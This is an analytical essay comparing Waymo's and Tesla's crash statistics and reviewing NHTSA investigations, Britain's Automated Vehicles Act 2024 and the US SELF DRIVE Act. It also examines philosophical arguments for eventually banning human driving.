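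The injury record looks more encouraging. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that sent someone to the hospital. Human drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes over 2 million miles at the rate Waymo uses as its benchmark in Austin. But that benchmark reflects the streets Waymo drives, while Tesla's cars keep to slower routes. Tesla also may not look for minor injuries as thoroughly as Waymo does.

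The Cybercab's record shows that a crash count alone can mislead. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the car's first two months in service. Four of them happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, according to the Turkish report *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* (Webtekno). The two that injured people happened in tests at higher speeds with a driver on board.

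More worryingly, a remote employee was driving in five of the robotaxi crashes, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. A robotaxi company can keep staff on hand to rescue its cars. If a privately owned car needed the same help, someone would have to provide it for as long as the owner kept the car.

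### Crashes without miles

Even these rough rates can be calculated only because Tesla told investors its total driverless miles, which federal rules don't require it to disclose. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox from 2021 to 2024, but could not calculate a rate for either. Ten crashes could be an excellent record or a terrible one, depending on whether the cars drove 20 million miles or 1 million.

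Crash rates for driver assistance are also hard to interpret. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in Teslas using driver assistance from January to September 2026. Crashes rose 160% from a year earlier on highways and 186% on other roads. Owners were also using FSD more, and the share of FSD miles driven on roads other than highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. Motorhead concludes that crashes grew faster than miles. That could mean the software got worse, but harder roads would also raise the crash rate.

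In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require companies to report miles, fleet size, road type and the method behind any public safety claim. Their letter notes that NHTSA describes its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). That is a reasonable use for the reports, but it leaves the government without the figures it would need to say whether one kind of driving is safer than another.

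Collecting the mileage data doesn't seem difficult. As part of a defect investigation, NHTSA ordered Tesla to provide its monthly mileage since July 2024 for each driving mode and vehicle model (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency could ask every company for similar data. It could also release more of what it already has, since Tesla is the only company that routinely redacts details of its crashes, according to the senators. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) also describes how the redactions make it hard to learn about individual deaths.

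### Why Tesla's safety claim is weaker than Waymo's

Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars. That would make FSD eight times safer. The sample is large: Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada. Luck is therefore not the problem. The comparison itself is much less fair than Waymo's:

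| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who drove | A computer | A computer and a supervising person |
| Crashes counted | The same outcome on both sides, such as an airbag deployment | Mainly airbag deployments for Tesla, crashes with a towed vehicle for everyone else |
| Roads | City streets, with human crash rates weighted to match | Wherever owners switch FSD on, against a national average |
| Human-driven vehicles | Passenger vehicles in the same counties | All vehicles nationwide |

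Many cars are towed after crashes in which no airbag deployed, so this mismatch makes human drivers look worse. Tesla says it chose the federal database of towed vehicles because, of those it considered, that one most closely matches the severity of its own major collisions. But the senators point out in their letter that Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag deployments. Tesla also separates highways from other roads nationwide by applying the ratio between them for its own manually driven cars.

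The age of the cars matters too. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, examined an earlier set of figures in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. On highways, the average American vehicle went 1.5 million miles between major collisions, Teslas with modern safety features and a person driving went 5 million, and Teslas using FSD went 8.9 million. Teslas using FSD therefore went nearly six times as far as the average vehicle, but only 1.8 times as far as similar Teslas driven by people, which already went more than three times as far as the average.

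Newer cars can't plausibly explain the whole gap, since a car's age made only a modest difference in Swiss Re's insurance data. Most of the gap probably comes from different drivers, easier roads and the mismatched crash definitions, none of which is evidence that the software makes driving safer.

Tesla agrees that comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas is the most direct test. In its European filing, it reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions under FSD, depending on the type of road. This is more believable than the eightfold claim, but owners choose when to use FSD, and Tesla acknowledges it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. If people take over in fog or around roadworks, the most dangerous miles are recorded as manual driving, which makes FSD look safer by comparison.

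Tesla's figures may also omit some crashes. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla might therefore not count a crash as an FSD crash if the driver grabbed the wheel six seconds earlier. A violent crash can destroy the equipment that sends Tesla the data, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it received none.

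Even a perfect version of this comparison would measure how safely a person and a computer drive together. If supervisors prevent nine in ten of the crashes that the computer would otherwise cause, the published rate could look excellent even though the car would cause ten times as many crashes without supervision. Tesla's test cars drove 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision caused by FSD, but trained employees supervised them. The distance is also short. Based on Tesla's figure for average American drivers, a system no better than they are would have about a 30% chance of covering it without a major collision.

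### What NHTSA is investigating

NHTSA's most advanced investigation of FSD concerns glare, fog and dust. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reviews nine crashes, one of them fatal. In these crashes, FSD either did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired or did not warn the driver until just before the impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data could have caused such crashes to be under-reported.

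In March 2026 the agency upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). It was still requesting information from Tesla in July. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* listed two other open investigations in March. One concerns how Tesla reports crashes. The other covers cars that broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights, and the agency opened it with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025).

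NHTSA also opened an audit on the day Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi entered service. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) examines how Tesla certified a car without manual controls under the federal safety standards, the binding rules on new vehicles. In October the agency began considering a petition, recorded in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), that alleges Tesla's robotaxis have sped near schools. The file lists four incidents and no crashes. None of these inquiries establishes that Teslas are more dangerous than human drivers, since NHTSA looks for specific defects and a car can have one and still crash less than average.

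### When households might own one

Tesla still sells households only driver assistance, but it now promises unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. It had previously promised this by the end of 2025, and Musk has been promoting the idea since 2016, so the new date deserves some scepticism. *Regulating Robotaxis*, by the law professors Bryant Walker Smith and Matthew Wansley, says other companies are also developing automated driving for personal cars and raises the possibility of kits that would convert cars people already own.

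Tesla has promised that in 2027 owners will be able to add their cars to its robotaxi network, but the cars would drive themselves only where that network operates. A household would own the car, and Tesla would run it while it drove itself. A fleet operator can therefore run privately owned cars, which matters for the argument about whether fleets are safer.

### Does it matter who owns the car?

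A privately owned car with the same software, sensors and remote support as a Waymo would presumably crash about as rarely on the same streets. Safety would then be a reason to replace human drivers, but not to discourage private ownership.

Walker Smith and Wansley accept much of this. They write that the advantages of automation matter less when comparing robotaxis with personal self-driving cars, because both have them. They reply that fleet cars could still be safer, because they would be newer and better maintained.

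The first personal self-driving cars will all be new, unless conversion kits become common. Their average age would take many years to match that of today's human-driven American vehicles, which is over twelve years. Robotaxis also cover far more miles a year than family cars, so even a fairly new one may be quite worn.

A self-driving car's age probably affects its safety much less than replacing the human driver does. Swiss Re's figures imply that drivers of cars of all ages have up to 25% more claims than drivers of newer cars. If ageing, privately owned self-driving cars had 25% more injury crashes than Waymo's fleet, they would still have about 78% fewer than human drivers, compared with 82% fewer for Waymo. This estimate is rough, partly because liability claims mostly concern harm to other people, so they largely leave out the better protection that newer cars give their own occupants.

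Maintenance could matter more for a self-driving car than for an ordinary one, because a dirty camera or an outdated computer affects how the car drives. Tesla's customers already have cars with several generations of hardware. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had received an update that Tesla said would stop glare from degrading the cameras, and in July it asked which hardware versions could use the update. A robotaxi company can take an outdated car out of service overnight, but a family that has paid for one will want to keep it.

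This is a good argument for regulating maintenance, but a government could do that without discouraging ownership. It could require regular inspections, or software that keeps the car from driving when a sensor fails or an important update is missing. Households could also lease their cars from a company that services them. Walker Smith and Wansley are right that a few fleet owners would find complex rules easier to follow than millions of households would, and that regulators might face less resistance. But the political convenience of fleets doesn't make privately owned cars unsafe.

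A more serious difference is where people would use their cars. A robotaxi doesn't go outside its zone, but a household may want a steering wheel so that it can drive to places the computer can't. If the computer drove half the miles with 82% fewer injury crashes and a person drove the rest at the average human rate, the household would have only 41% fewer injury crashes overall. A family without a car might rent one for the same trip, so ownership isn't entirely the cause. But having a car at home makes driving more convenient, and people who rarely drive may get worse at it.

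Tesla's plan for 2027 could settle much of this argument, because researchers could compare household cars and company cars directly if both ran the same software in the same zones. Tesla would need to publish miles and crashes for each group, broken down by road type, vehicle age, hardware, software version and whether a person was driving. Waymo could help sooner by publishing crash rates for the older and newer cars in its fleet.

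Comparing the company's cars with household cars would take a lot of driving. Suppose the company's cars had Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If household cars had twice that rate, researchers would need about 37 million miles from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 25% difference would take about 420 million miles from each, more than all of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026. Researchers could therefore find out fairly quickly if household cars had a much higher crash rate, but a small difference might take years to detect.

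## How safe the law requires self-driving cars to be: Britain's 2024 Act and the SELF DRIVE Act

Lawmakers can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles of data on every kind of self-driving car before deciding which ones to allow. Britain has chosen to compare the car with a careful human driver. The leading bill in the US Congress would have manufacturers argue that their cars are not unreasonably dangerous, and doesn't mention a standard based on human drivers.

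### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a car can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without these cars. The secretary can't authorise any car under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

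A careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If nine in ten drivers have one crash per million miles, the tenth has 11, and all drive equally far, the average is two. A self-driving car with 1.5 crashes per million miles would then crash 25% less than the average driver but 50% more than the careful ones, so it would pass a test against the average but fail Britain's test against careful drivers. PACTS (2024), a charity that advises Parliament on transport safety, called the British standard a high bar.

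The standard came out of a four-year review by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England, Wales and Scotland. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes the options they considered: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Read literally, the second option is the strictest, since a fleet would fail it by causing a single crash. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. When the government later proposed the careful driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

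In June 2026 the department published a draft of the statement for public comment. The Act would have allowed a higher standard, but the draft requires only that self-driving cars be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Some people had told the department that this was unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would delay cars that could already make the roads safer.

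The department hasn't defined "careful and competent" in numbers either, which weakens the point about measurement. Its argument for international consistency is better. A draft United Nations regulation, which could come into force in early 2027, also requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. A company could then use much of the same evidence in several countries.

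### A driving test for computers

Most of the draft statement's ten principles describe how a good driver behaves. A self-driving car should obey traffic law, respond to hazards early, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and interact safely with pedestrians and emergency crews. British driving examiners already judge people on much the same things. The agency that runs the driving test has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt the examiners' framework for computers.

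The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar but more precise standard for automated lane-keeping systems. It would compare the system with somebody who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner. Such a person probably drives much better than average, and is easier to picture than a "careful and competent" driver, a phrase that people in the British government's public workshops found ambiguous. They liked one participant's suggestion of using the advanced driving exam as a benchmark.

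A test of behaviour seems more informative for a computer than for a person, because some people drive carefully during the test and speed afterwards, while a computer doesn't change how it drives because it is being tested. However, it may fail in a situation that the test didn't include, as Waymo's cars did around stopped school buses. The department expects that if each car behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. This is a reasonable guess, but only crash records can confirm it.

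The draft sets no numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department argues, correctly, that early British fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one. A pilot of 100 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would cover 4 million miles a year. Over that distance, human drivers on the American streets in Waymo's comparison would have fewer than one serious-injury crash, so a year without one would show almost nothing about whether the pilot's cars were safer.

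This is a good reason not to require a number before authorising a car, but a weaker reason not to require one later. The Act requires the secretary to assess self-driving cars' performance every year, and a large fleet could produce enough data within a few years. The department could announce now what crash rate it would expect by then. Companies would know the target in advance, and ministers would find it harder to adjust the standard to fit the results.

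Evidence about careful drivers will be harder to find. Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use people in comparable places who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. That is the right group for this standard, but nobody knows their crash rate. Developers will probably have to rely on computer models of an attentive driver, such as the one Waymo uses. The department bases its own optimism mainly on Waymo's results against ordinary American drivers, which it acknowledges come from one company in another country.

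The Act's other aim, safer roads overall, depends on which trips self-driving cars replace. If they crash half as often as the average car, at least half of their miles have to replace human driving for total crashes to fall. This assumes the other miles either replace train journeys, which carry almost no crash risk, or are trips people wouldn't otherwise have made. Self-driving cars will probably meet that condition easily at first. But an examiner can't tell from a test drive whether the passengers would otherwise have taken the train, so this part of the Act depends on monitoring after the cars are in use.

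The draft also says that cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group of road users. A fleet could reduce total injuries by protecting its passengers very well, even while hitting more cyclists. Waymo's record so far shows large reductions in injuries to cyclists and pedestrians too.

Britain does not yet have a working approval system. In June 2026 it had no large-scale self-driving service, and the department still had to consult on how authorisation would work. The UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gave the second half of 2027 as the date for the remaining regulations. Companies that want to run commercial pilots before then can apply for a special order for their vehicles, and officials intend to assess applications using the adapted driving-test framework. These pilots can produce some British evidence before the full system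 exists, although probably not enough to conclude much about injuries.

### What an American manufacturer would have to show

The US has no federal law dedicated to the safety of self-driving cars. Members of Congress introduced versions of the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017 and 2021, but neither became law, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The 2026 version is H.R. 7390, the *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research In Vehicle Evolution Act*.

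The bill before the U.S. Congress would require a manufacturer to prepare a safety case before selling a self-driving car. The safety case would have to describe the car's hardware and software, the conditions in which it can drive, and how the company looked for hazards. It would also have to explain how the car meets a list of competencies, including detecting pedestrians and school buses, following traffic law, and stopping safely when something goes wrong.

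For school buses, the manufacturer would claim that its car responds appropriately, explain why its sensors and software make that likely, and support the explanation with test results. It would also disclose its acceptance criteria, meaning how good those results had to be, but the bill lets the manufacturer choose them. One company might require its car to stop for 999 of 1,000 buses in simulation, while another might require 99,999 of 100,000.

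NHTSA could ask to see the safety case but would not have to approve it before the car went on sale. American carmakers already certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the bill would extend this system to automated driving. In Britain, the government will decide whether a car passes.

A manufacturer could choose a human benchmark as its acceptance criterion, and NHTSA could write more detailed rules on the competencies, but the text doesn't require either to compare the car with a person. An "unreasonable risk" standard can still be stricter in one respect than a test based on average crash rates, because a fleet might crash far less than human drivers and still have a dangerous fault that its maker could easily fix. Waymo, for example, issued a recall over school buses despite its excellent injury record.

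But the wording may be hard to enforce. Sidley points out that federal safety standards must use objective terms, while the bill relies on words such as "appropriately", "sufficient" and "relevant". If NHTSA decided that a car didn't respond appropriately to cyclists, the manufacturer could argue in court that the word has no fixed meaning. The bill lets NHTSA specify objectively what topics a safety case should cover, which is easier than specifying objectively how well a car should drive.

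The bill would at least solve part of the missing-mileage problem. Manufacturers would have to report their total automated miles every quarter, along with crashes that involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Outsiders could then calculate rough crash rates for companies other than Waymo, if NHTSA didn't treat the mileage as confidential. But the bill doesn't require companies to break down their miles by city or road type, so a fair comparison with human drivers would still be difficult. The mileage requirement would also expire after five years, perhaps just as personal self-driving cars were becoming common.

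### What states could still do

States decide who may drive and which cars may use their roads, so they hold most of the power to discourage driving. The bill would limit some of this power, but only over self-driving cars. A state or city could not prohibit a manufacturer from selling a self-driving car if the manufacturer had prepared a safety case for it. It also could not require companies to send it separate reports on crashes they already report to the federal government.

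| State or city measure | Under the bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| A ban on selling self-driving cars that have a safety case | Not allowed |
| Separate reports on serious self-driving crashes | Not allowed |
| Vehicle registration, inspections and insurance rules | Allowed by name |
| Traffic laws and congestion management | Allowed by name |
| Taxes and per-mile charges | Not mentioned, and probably allowed |
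| Driving licences for people | Not mentioned, and probably allowed |
| Permits to operate a robotaxi service | Unclear |

The bill probably allows taxes, because a tax doesn't normally prohibit a sale. A per-mile charge would be legally safer if the state presented it as a way to manage congestion, which the bill expressly allows. A tax so high that it worked as a ban might not be allowed, since the bill covers laws that prohibit sales "in whole or in part". A tax only on human-driven cars wouldn't raise this problem.

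The same reasoning applies to driving licences. A harder test for human drivers doesn't stop anyone from selling a self-driving car, and might even increase sales. Fischer (2026) explains in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the Transportation Department's national strategy of September 2026 also leaves licensing, registration and traffic enforcement with the states. The strategy has no legal force, but it suggests that the administration isn't trying to take those powers away.

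Permits for robotaxi services are the hardest case. The bill refers to making, importing and selling cars and introducing them into interstate commerce, but not to using them afterwards. Sidley thinks this leaves room for states to regulate cars already in use, for example by revoking an operating licence. A company would presumably argue that a car nobody may use is effectively banned, even if it can be sold, and the courts would have to decide.

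Brooks, of the Center for Auto Safety, objected that the draft was a broad and unnecessary claim of federal authority that would remove accountability to state and local governments. That objection seems fair for approval of the cars themselves, because a state could lose the power to keep a car off the market without the federal government having to check it first. It doesn't apply to human driving, because the bill doesn't limit what states may do about that.

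### Stalled bills and new federal rules

Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act in January 2026, and Latta introduced the bill on February 5. Five days later, a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send it to the full committee, according to the U.S. Congress record. Bloomberg Government reported that an industry group representing Waymo and several carmakers supported the bill and that unions opposed it.

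The SELF DRIVE Act then stalled. The full committee advanced a related bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, without any major provisions on self-driving cars. By June, committee members still hadn't reached a bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

In May another House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill. It would require manufacturers of self-driving trucks to show in a safety case that the truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven vehicle. The leading bill on cars has no such benchmark. There are reasons to be stricter with trucks, such as the greater damage they do in a crash, but none of them explains why a comparison with human drivers would make sense for trucks and not for cars.

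The truck bill still doesn't specify which human driver to use as the benchmark. If manufacturers may use the average driver, the standard would be lower than the British one. But professional truck drivers have to pass a harder test than car drivers, so their average may be closer to the British standard of "careful and competent".

The SELF DRIVE Act was left out of that transport bill, and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, written in summer 2026, described its passage in the current Congress as unlikely. Members facing the midterm elections had little reason to vote on a subject that divided both parties over jobs and state powers. In July Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a narrower measure, with a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws and mandatory safety management systems for the companies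 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

Democrats did well in the November elections and will take over the House committees. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen, the likely next chair of the transport committee, has said the committee will not start from scratch on the transport bill. That is encouraging for the truck provisions, but a different committee handles car safety. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

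Wilson also reports a Georgetown Climate Center estimate that the transport bill would lead to more than 1,050 additional crash deaths a year, which is part of why campaigners dispute the bill's priorities. Whether or not the estimate is right, the bill reflects how legislators often demand more evidence about a new machine than about a familiar policy. It would require proof that a self-driving truck is as safe as a human-driven one, but no comparable proof that the bill's road spending will be safe.

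NHTSA is working on its own driving standards. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency plans to start by asking the public which "behavioral competencies" a self-driving car should have and how to test them. Morrison wants tests objective enough that a manufacturer can be certain whether its car passes. Such tests would fill the gap that Sidley found in the SELF DRIVE Act.

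They would also resemble the British approach, with an examiner's list of things a car should be able to do. In July NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE affiliate to help develop them. The Eno Center reports that Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, warned against letting this work replace binding rules. The warning is reasonable, since companies are already putting thousands of cars on the road and Morrison's schedule could leave the US without a driving standard for another two years.

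US regulators are moving faster to change rules that stand in the way of self-driving cars. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to stop requiring a brake pedal in cars that no human will ever drive, while keeping the requirement for all other cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). The agency is also reconsidering requirements for mirrors and several other controls, and in October it proposed cyan lights for automated vehicles, according to Carter's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (2026).

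Until those changes take effect, a company whose car doesn't meet the old standards needs an exemption. In July, Zoox received permission to deploy up to 2,500 of its robotaxis a year for two years, under closer federal supervision, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The law caps each exemption at 2,500 vehicles a year, and a separate draft bill in January would have raised the cap to 90,000. A cap is a sensible way to allow a car before its safety record is conclusive, because it limits the harm if the regulator is wrong.

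### Slightly safer now or much safer later?

The argument for a low bar is that human drivers keep doing harm while a country waits for safer self-driving cars. The 2017 RAND study that Waymo cites in favour of early release compared allowing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment saved more lives in most of RAND's scenarios, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. Cars take a long time to spread, so a country that waits for an almost perfect one starts replacing human drivers years later.

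The answer could change if early crashes turned the public against the technology. About 36,600 people died on American roads in 2025. If cars that were 10% safer replaced a tenth of all human driving, they would prevent about 370 deaths a year, or roughly 1,800 over five years. If later cars were 80% safer, but a scandal delayed their takeover of the same tenth of driving by a year, the delay would lead to about 2,900 more deaths. That is more than the early cars would have prevented in five years.

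Surveys suggest that this worry has some basis. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019) and concluded that the cars would need to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate the risk. In British research that the Department for Transport cites, the consultancy DG Cities found that many people didn't put safety first, but that a standard above careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support.

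People may not mean these figures very precisely. Someone who answers "five times safer" in a survey may still take a robotaxi when it is convenient, and Waymo gives tens of thousands of rides a day in California to people who have presumably not checked its injury statistics. Surveys are probably a better guide to how people would react to a rule imposed on them than to whether they would choose to take a ride.

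There is also a moral objection to treating a 10% improvement as enough. A car that is slightly safer than the average driver may still kill someone whom a careful driver would have avoided. It would save more people than it killed, but those killed would be different people and would have had no say in the matter. The British standard largely meets this objection because it is meant to make a self-driving car no more dangerous to a pedestrian than a careful human driver would be. The drawback is that bad drivers may kill some people while developers work to meet the higher standard.

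Waymo's cars have less than a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers on similar streets, so the company would probably meet any of the proposed standards, including the one in the Chinese survey, in the cities where it has driven most. The choice of standard matters much more for newer companies with short records, and for any company that starts driving in snow or on freeways.

A standard just below "careful and competent" could still make sense for small, supervised fleets, since developers learn from real driving and a fleet of 100 cars can do only limited harm. For cars on general sale, the British standard seems about right, because it requires no more than people already expect of a good driver, and Waymo's record suggests that a company can meet it.

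### Permission for computers, no protection for drivers

Neither law requires a safety finding before the government can restrict human drivers or car owners. Britain's statement of principles applies only when officials judge a self-driving car. The Act does not require Parliament to wait for that statement, or to show that a computer drives better, before introducing a harder driving test or a higher car tax.

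Even if a self-driving car met the British standard, the government would have little reason to stop careful people from driving. The standard only requires a car to be as safe as careful and competent drivers, so replacing those drivers with cars that only just pass wouldn't reduce crashes. Meeting the standard would support action against dangerous drivers, or perhaps an offer to replace everyone's car with one that always drives as well as a careful person. To justify a general ban on human driving on safety grounds, the government would need evidence that self-driving cars were clearly safer than careful drivers, and the Act doesn't require anyone to collect it.

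The SELF DRIVE Act would give even less support to a ban on human-driven cars, because a manufacturer could complete a safety case without comparing its car with any human driver. The bill would not prevent such a ban either, because it would protect self-driving cars that have a safety case from state bans but would not protect human-driven cars. Any legal obstacle to a state limiting human-driven cars would have to come from the state's own constitution or other federal law.

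Politically, the bar would be much higher. The SELF DRIVE Act would take nothing away from drivers, yet it passed its subcommittee by only one vote. The federal government isn't preparing people for a ban either. According to Fischer, it expects in its September strategy that human-driven and automated vehicles will share the roads for a long time.

One small provision of the bill does connect a safety case with a limit on human control. Federal law generally bars manufacturers from disabling safety equipment. The bill would let them temporarily disable a car's manual controls for safety reasons while the computer is driving, but only if they had prepared a safety case. The steering wheel might then not respond if a passenger grabbed it in a panic, but it would work again once the person took over driving. The manufacturer would not have to show that the computer drove better than the passenger.

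## The proposal to ban human driving

In March 2015 Elon Musk suggested that governments might eventually outlaw human-driven cars. The investor Reid Hoffman took up the idea in *Driving in the Networked Age* and asked how soon it would happen. Several philosophers and lawyers have since argued for such a ban once self-driving cars are good enough. Their case depends entirely on computers driving more safely than people, so anyone who wants a ban on this ground needs evidence that they do.

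### The argument, step by step

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard made the best-known version of this proposal in 2017. They wrote that once self-driving cars are safer than people, a human driver will be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". Nobody would let a company sell a robot that drove as if drunk, and Sparrow and Howard see no reason to be more lenient with a person who is just as dangerous compared with a self-driving car.

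Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, quote that line and supply a more careful argument for it. With the step from morality to law added, it goes roughly like this:

1. If two ways of making a trip work equally well, cost about the same and are equally available, it is wrong to choose the one that puts other people at significantly higher risk of death or injury.
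2. Driving puts other people at significantly higher risk than riding in a self-driving car.
3. Self-driving cars are as easy to get as ordinary cars, cost about the same and serve the same purposes equally well.
4. So it is wrong to drive.
5. The state should forbid people to put others at significant risk for no good reason, as it does with drunk driving.
6. So the state should ban human driving on public roads.

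The argument needs premise 2. If computers and people were equally safe, a person who chose to drive would add no risk. A safety advantage for passengers alone wouldn't be enough either, because these writers mostly accept that adults may risk their own lives. Verdict's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (2016) compares self-driving cars with seat belts and motorcycle helmets. There is at least an intelligible libertarian case for letting people refuse belts and helmets, it argues, but many of the people self-driving cars would protect are in other vehicles.

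Sparrow and Howard put much less weight on premise 3. They think it is unethical to sell a self-driving car until it is safer than human drivers, and that human driving should be illegal once it is. On their view, the same evidence would justify both allowing self-driving cars and requiring them. Bhargava and Berkey's conditions on cost and availability improve on this view, because someone who can't get a self-driving car isn't refusing a safer option.

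The authors disagree most about premise 5. Turner (2025), in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, defends a principle much like premise 1 but notes that a practice can be wrong without the law having to ban it. Bhargava and Berkey compare human driving with refusing a vaccine, which also puts other people at risk. They add that a ban on ordinary cars should be easier to justify than a vaccine mandate, because only the mandate interferes with people's bodies.

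Sparrow and Howard's argument doesn't yet apply to anyone. They define a self-driving car as Level 5, and no such car exists. They would also accept a Level 4 car that could handle cities and paved country roads, but today's robotaxis operate in too few places to meet even that standard.

### How much danger one driver adds

On city streets, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars have 0.67. Over 10,000 miles a year, the difference is 0.031 crashes, so a person would have, on average, one more injury crash than a Waymo about every 32 years.

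The answer changes a good deal with the kind of crash and the kind of driver:

| Crashes counted | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate | Years of driving per extra crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 32 |
| Any injury, if every Waymo carried a passenger | 3.77 | about 1.05 | 37 |
| Any injury, for a driver twice as safe as average | about 1.9 | 0.67 | about 80 |
| Injury crashes with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 0.74 | 0.09 | about 150 |
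| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 500 |
| Death | about 0.022 | 0 to 0.011 | 4,500 to 9,000 |

For the moral argument, the figure of 32 years overstates the danger, because it includes crashes that hurt only the driver or the driver's passengers. The figure of 150 years understates it, because it leaves out people in other cars. So an average driver probably adds one crash that injures a third party every 32 to 150 years. Most of these injuries are minor. Over fifty years of driving, the chance of an extra crash that kills or seriously injures somebody is about one in ten.

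Governments have banned risks this large. By a commonly cited estimate, a driver at the usual American alcohol limit is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one. Human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes as Waymo's cars, so the "drunk robot" comparison is reasonable as a ratio.

The comparison with drunk driving is weaker when measured by the amount of harm. Drunk driving that quadruples the average human crash rate adds about 11 injury crashes per million miles, while driving instead of riding in a Waymo adds about 3. A mile of drunk driving therefore causes three or four times as much avoidable harm as a mile of ordinary driving. But people drive sober far more often. A year of ordinary driving adds about as much risk as nearly 300 ten-mile trips at the alcohol limit, and the law punishes people for even one such trip.

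Governments also tolerate risks this large. Turner points out that much lower highway speed limits would prevent crashes, but people don't want to lose the time. How hard a risk is to avoid seems to matter as well as its size. Somebody who has been drinking can usually take a taxi instead of driving, but in most of the United States, somebody who gave up driving altogether would still lose their way of getting to work.

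A ban can be slow to come even when a cheap alternative exists. According to Turner, the United States didn't end the use of lead paint in homes until 1978, although an equally good substitute existed by the 1950s.

### How much safer would the cars have to be?

Verdict considers a ban if self-driving cars were ten, a hundred or a thousand times safer than human drivers, and argues for an eventual ban without choosing a number. Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, argue for a ban once the cars are "significantly safer". Turner also requires a significant reduction in harm but does not specify how large it must be.

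Bhargava and Berkey come closest to giving a figure, saying in a footnote that any plausible view would count even a 5 or 10% greater risk to large populations as significant. On Waymo's figures, human drivers are about 460% riskier than its cars, well above that threshold.

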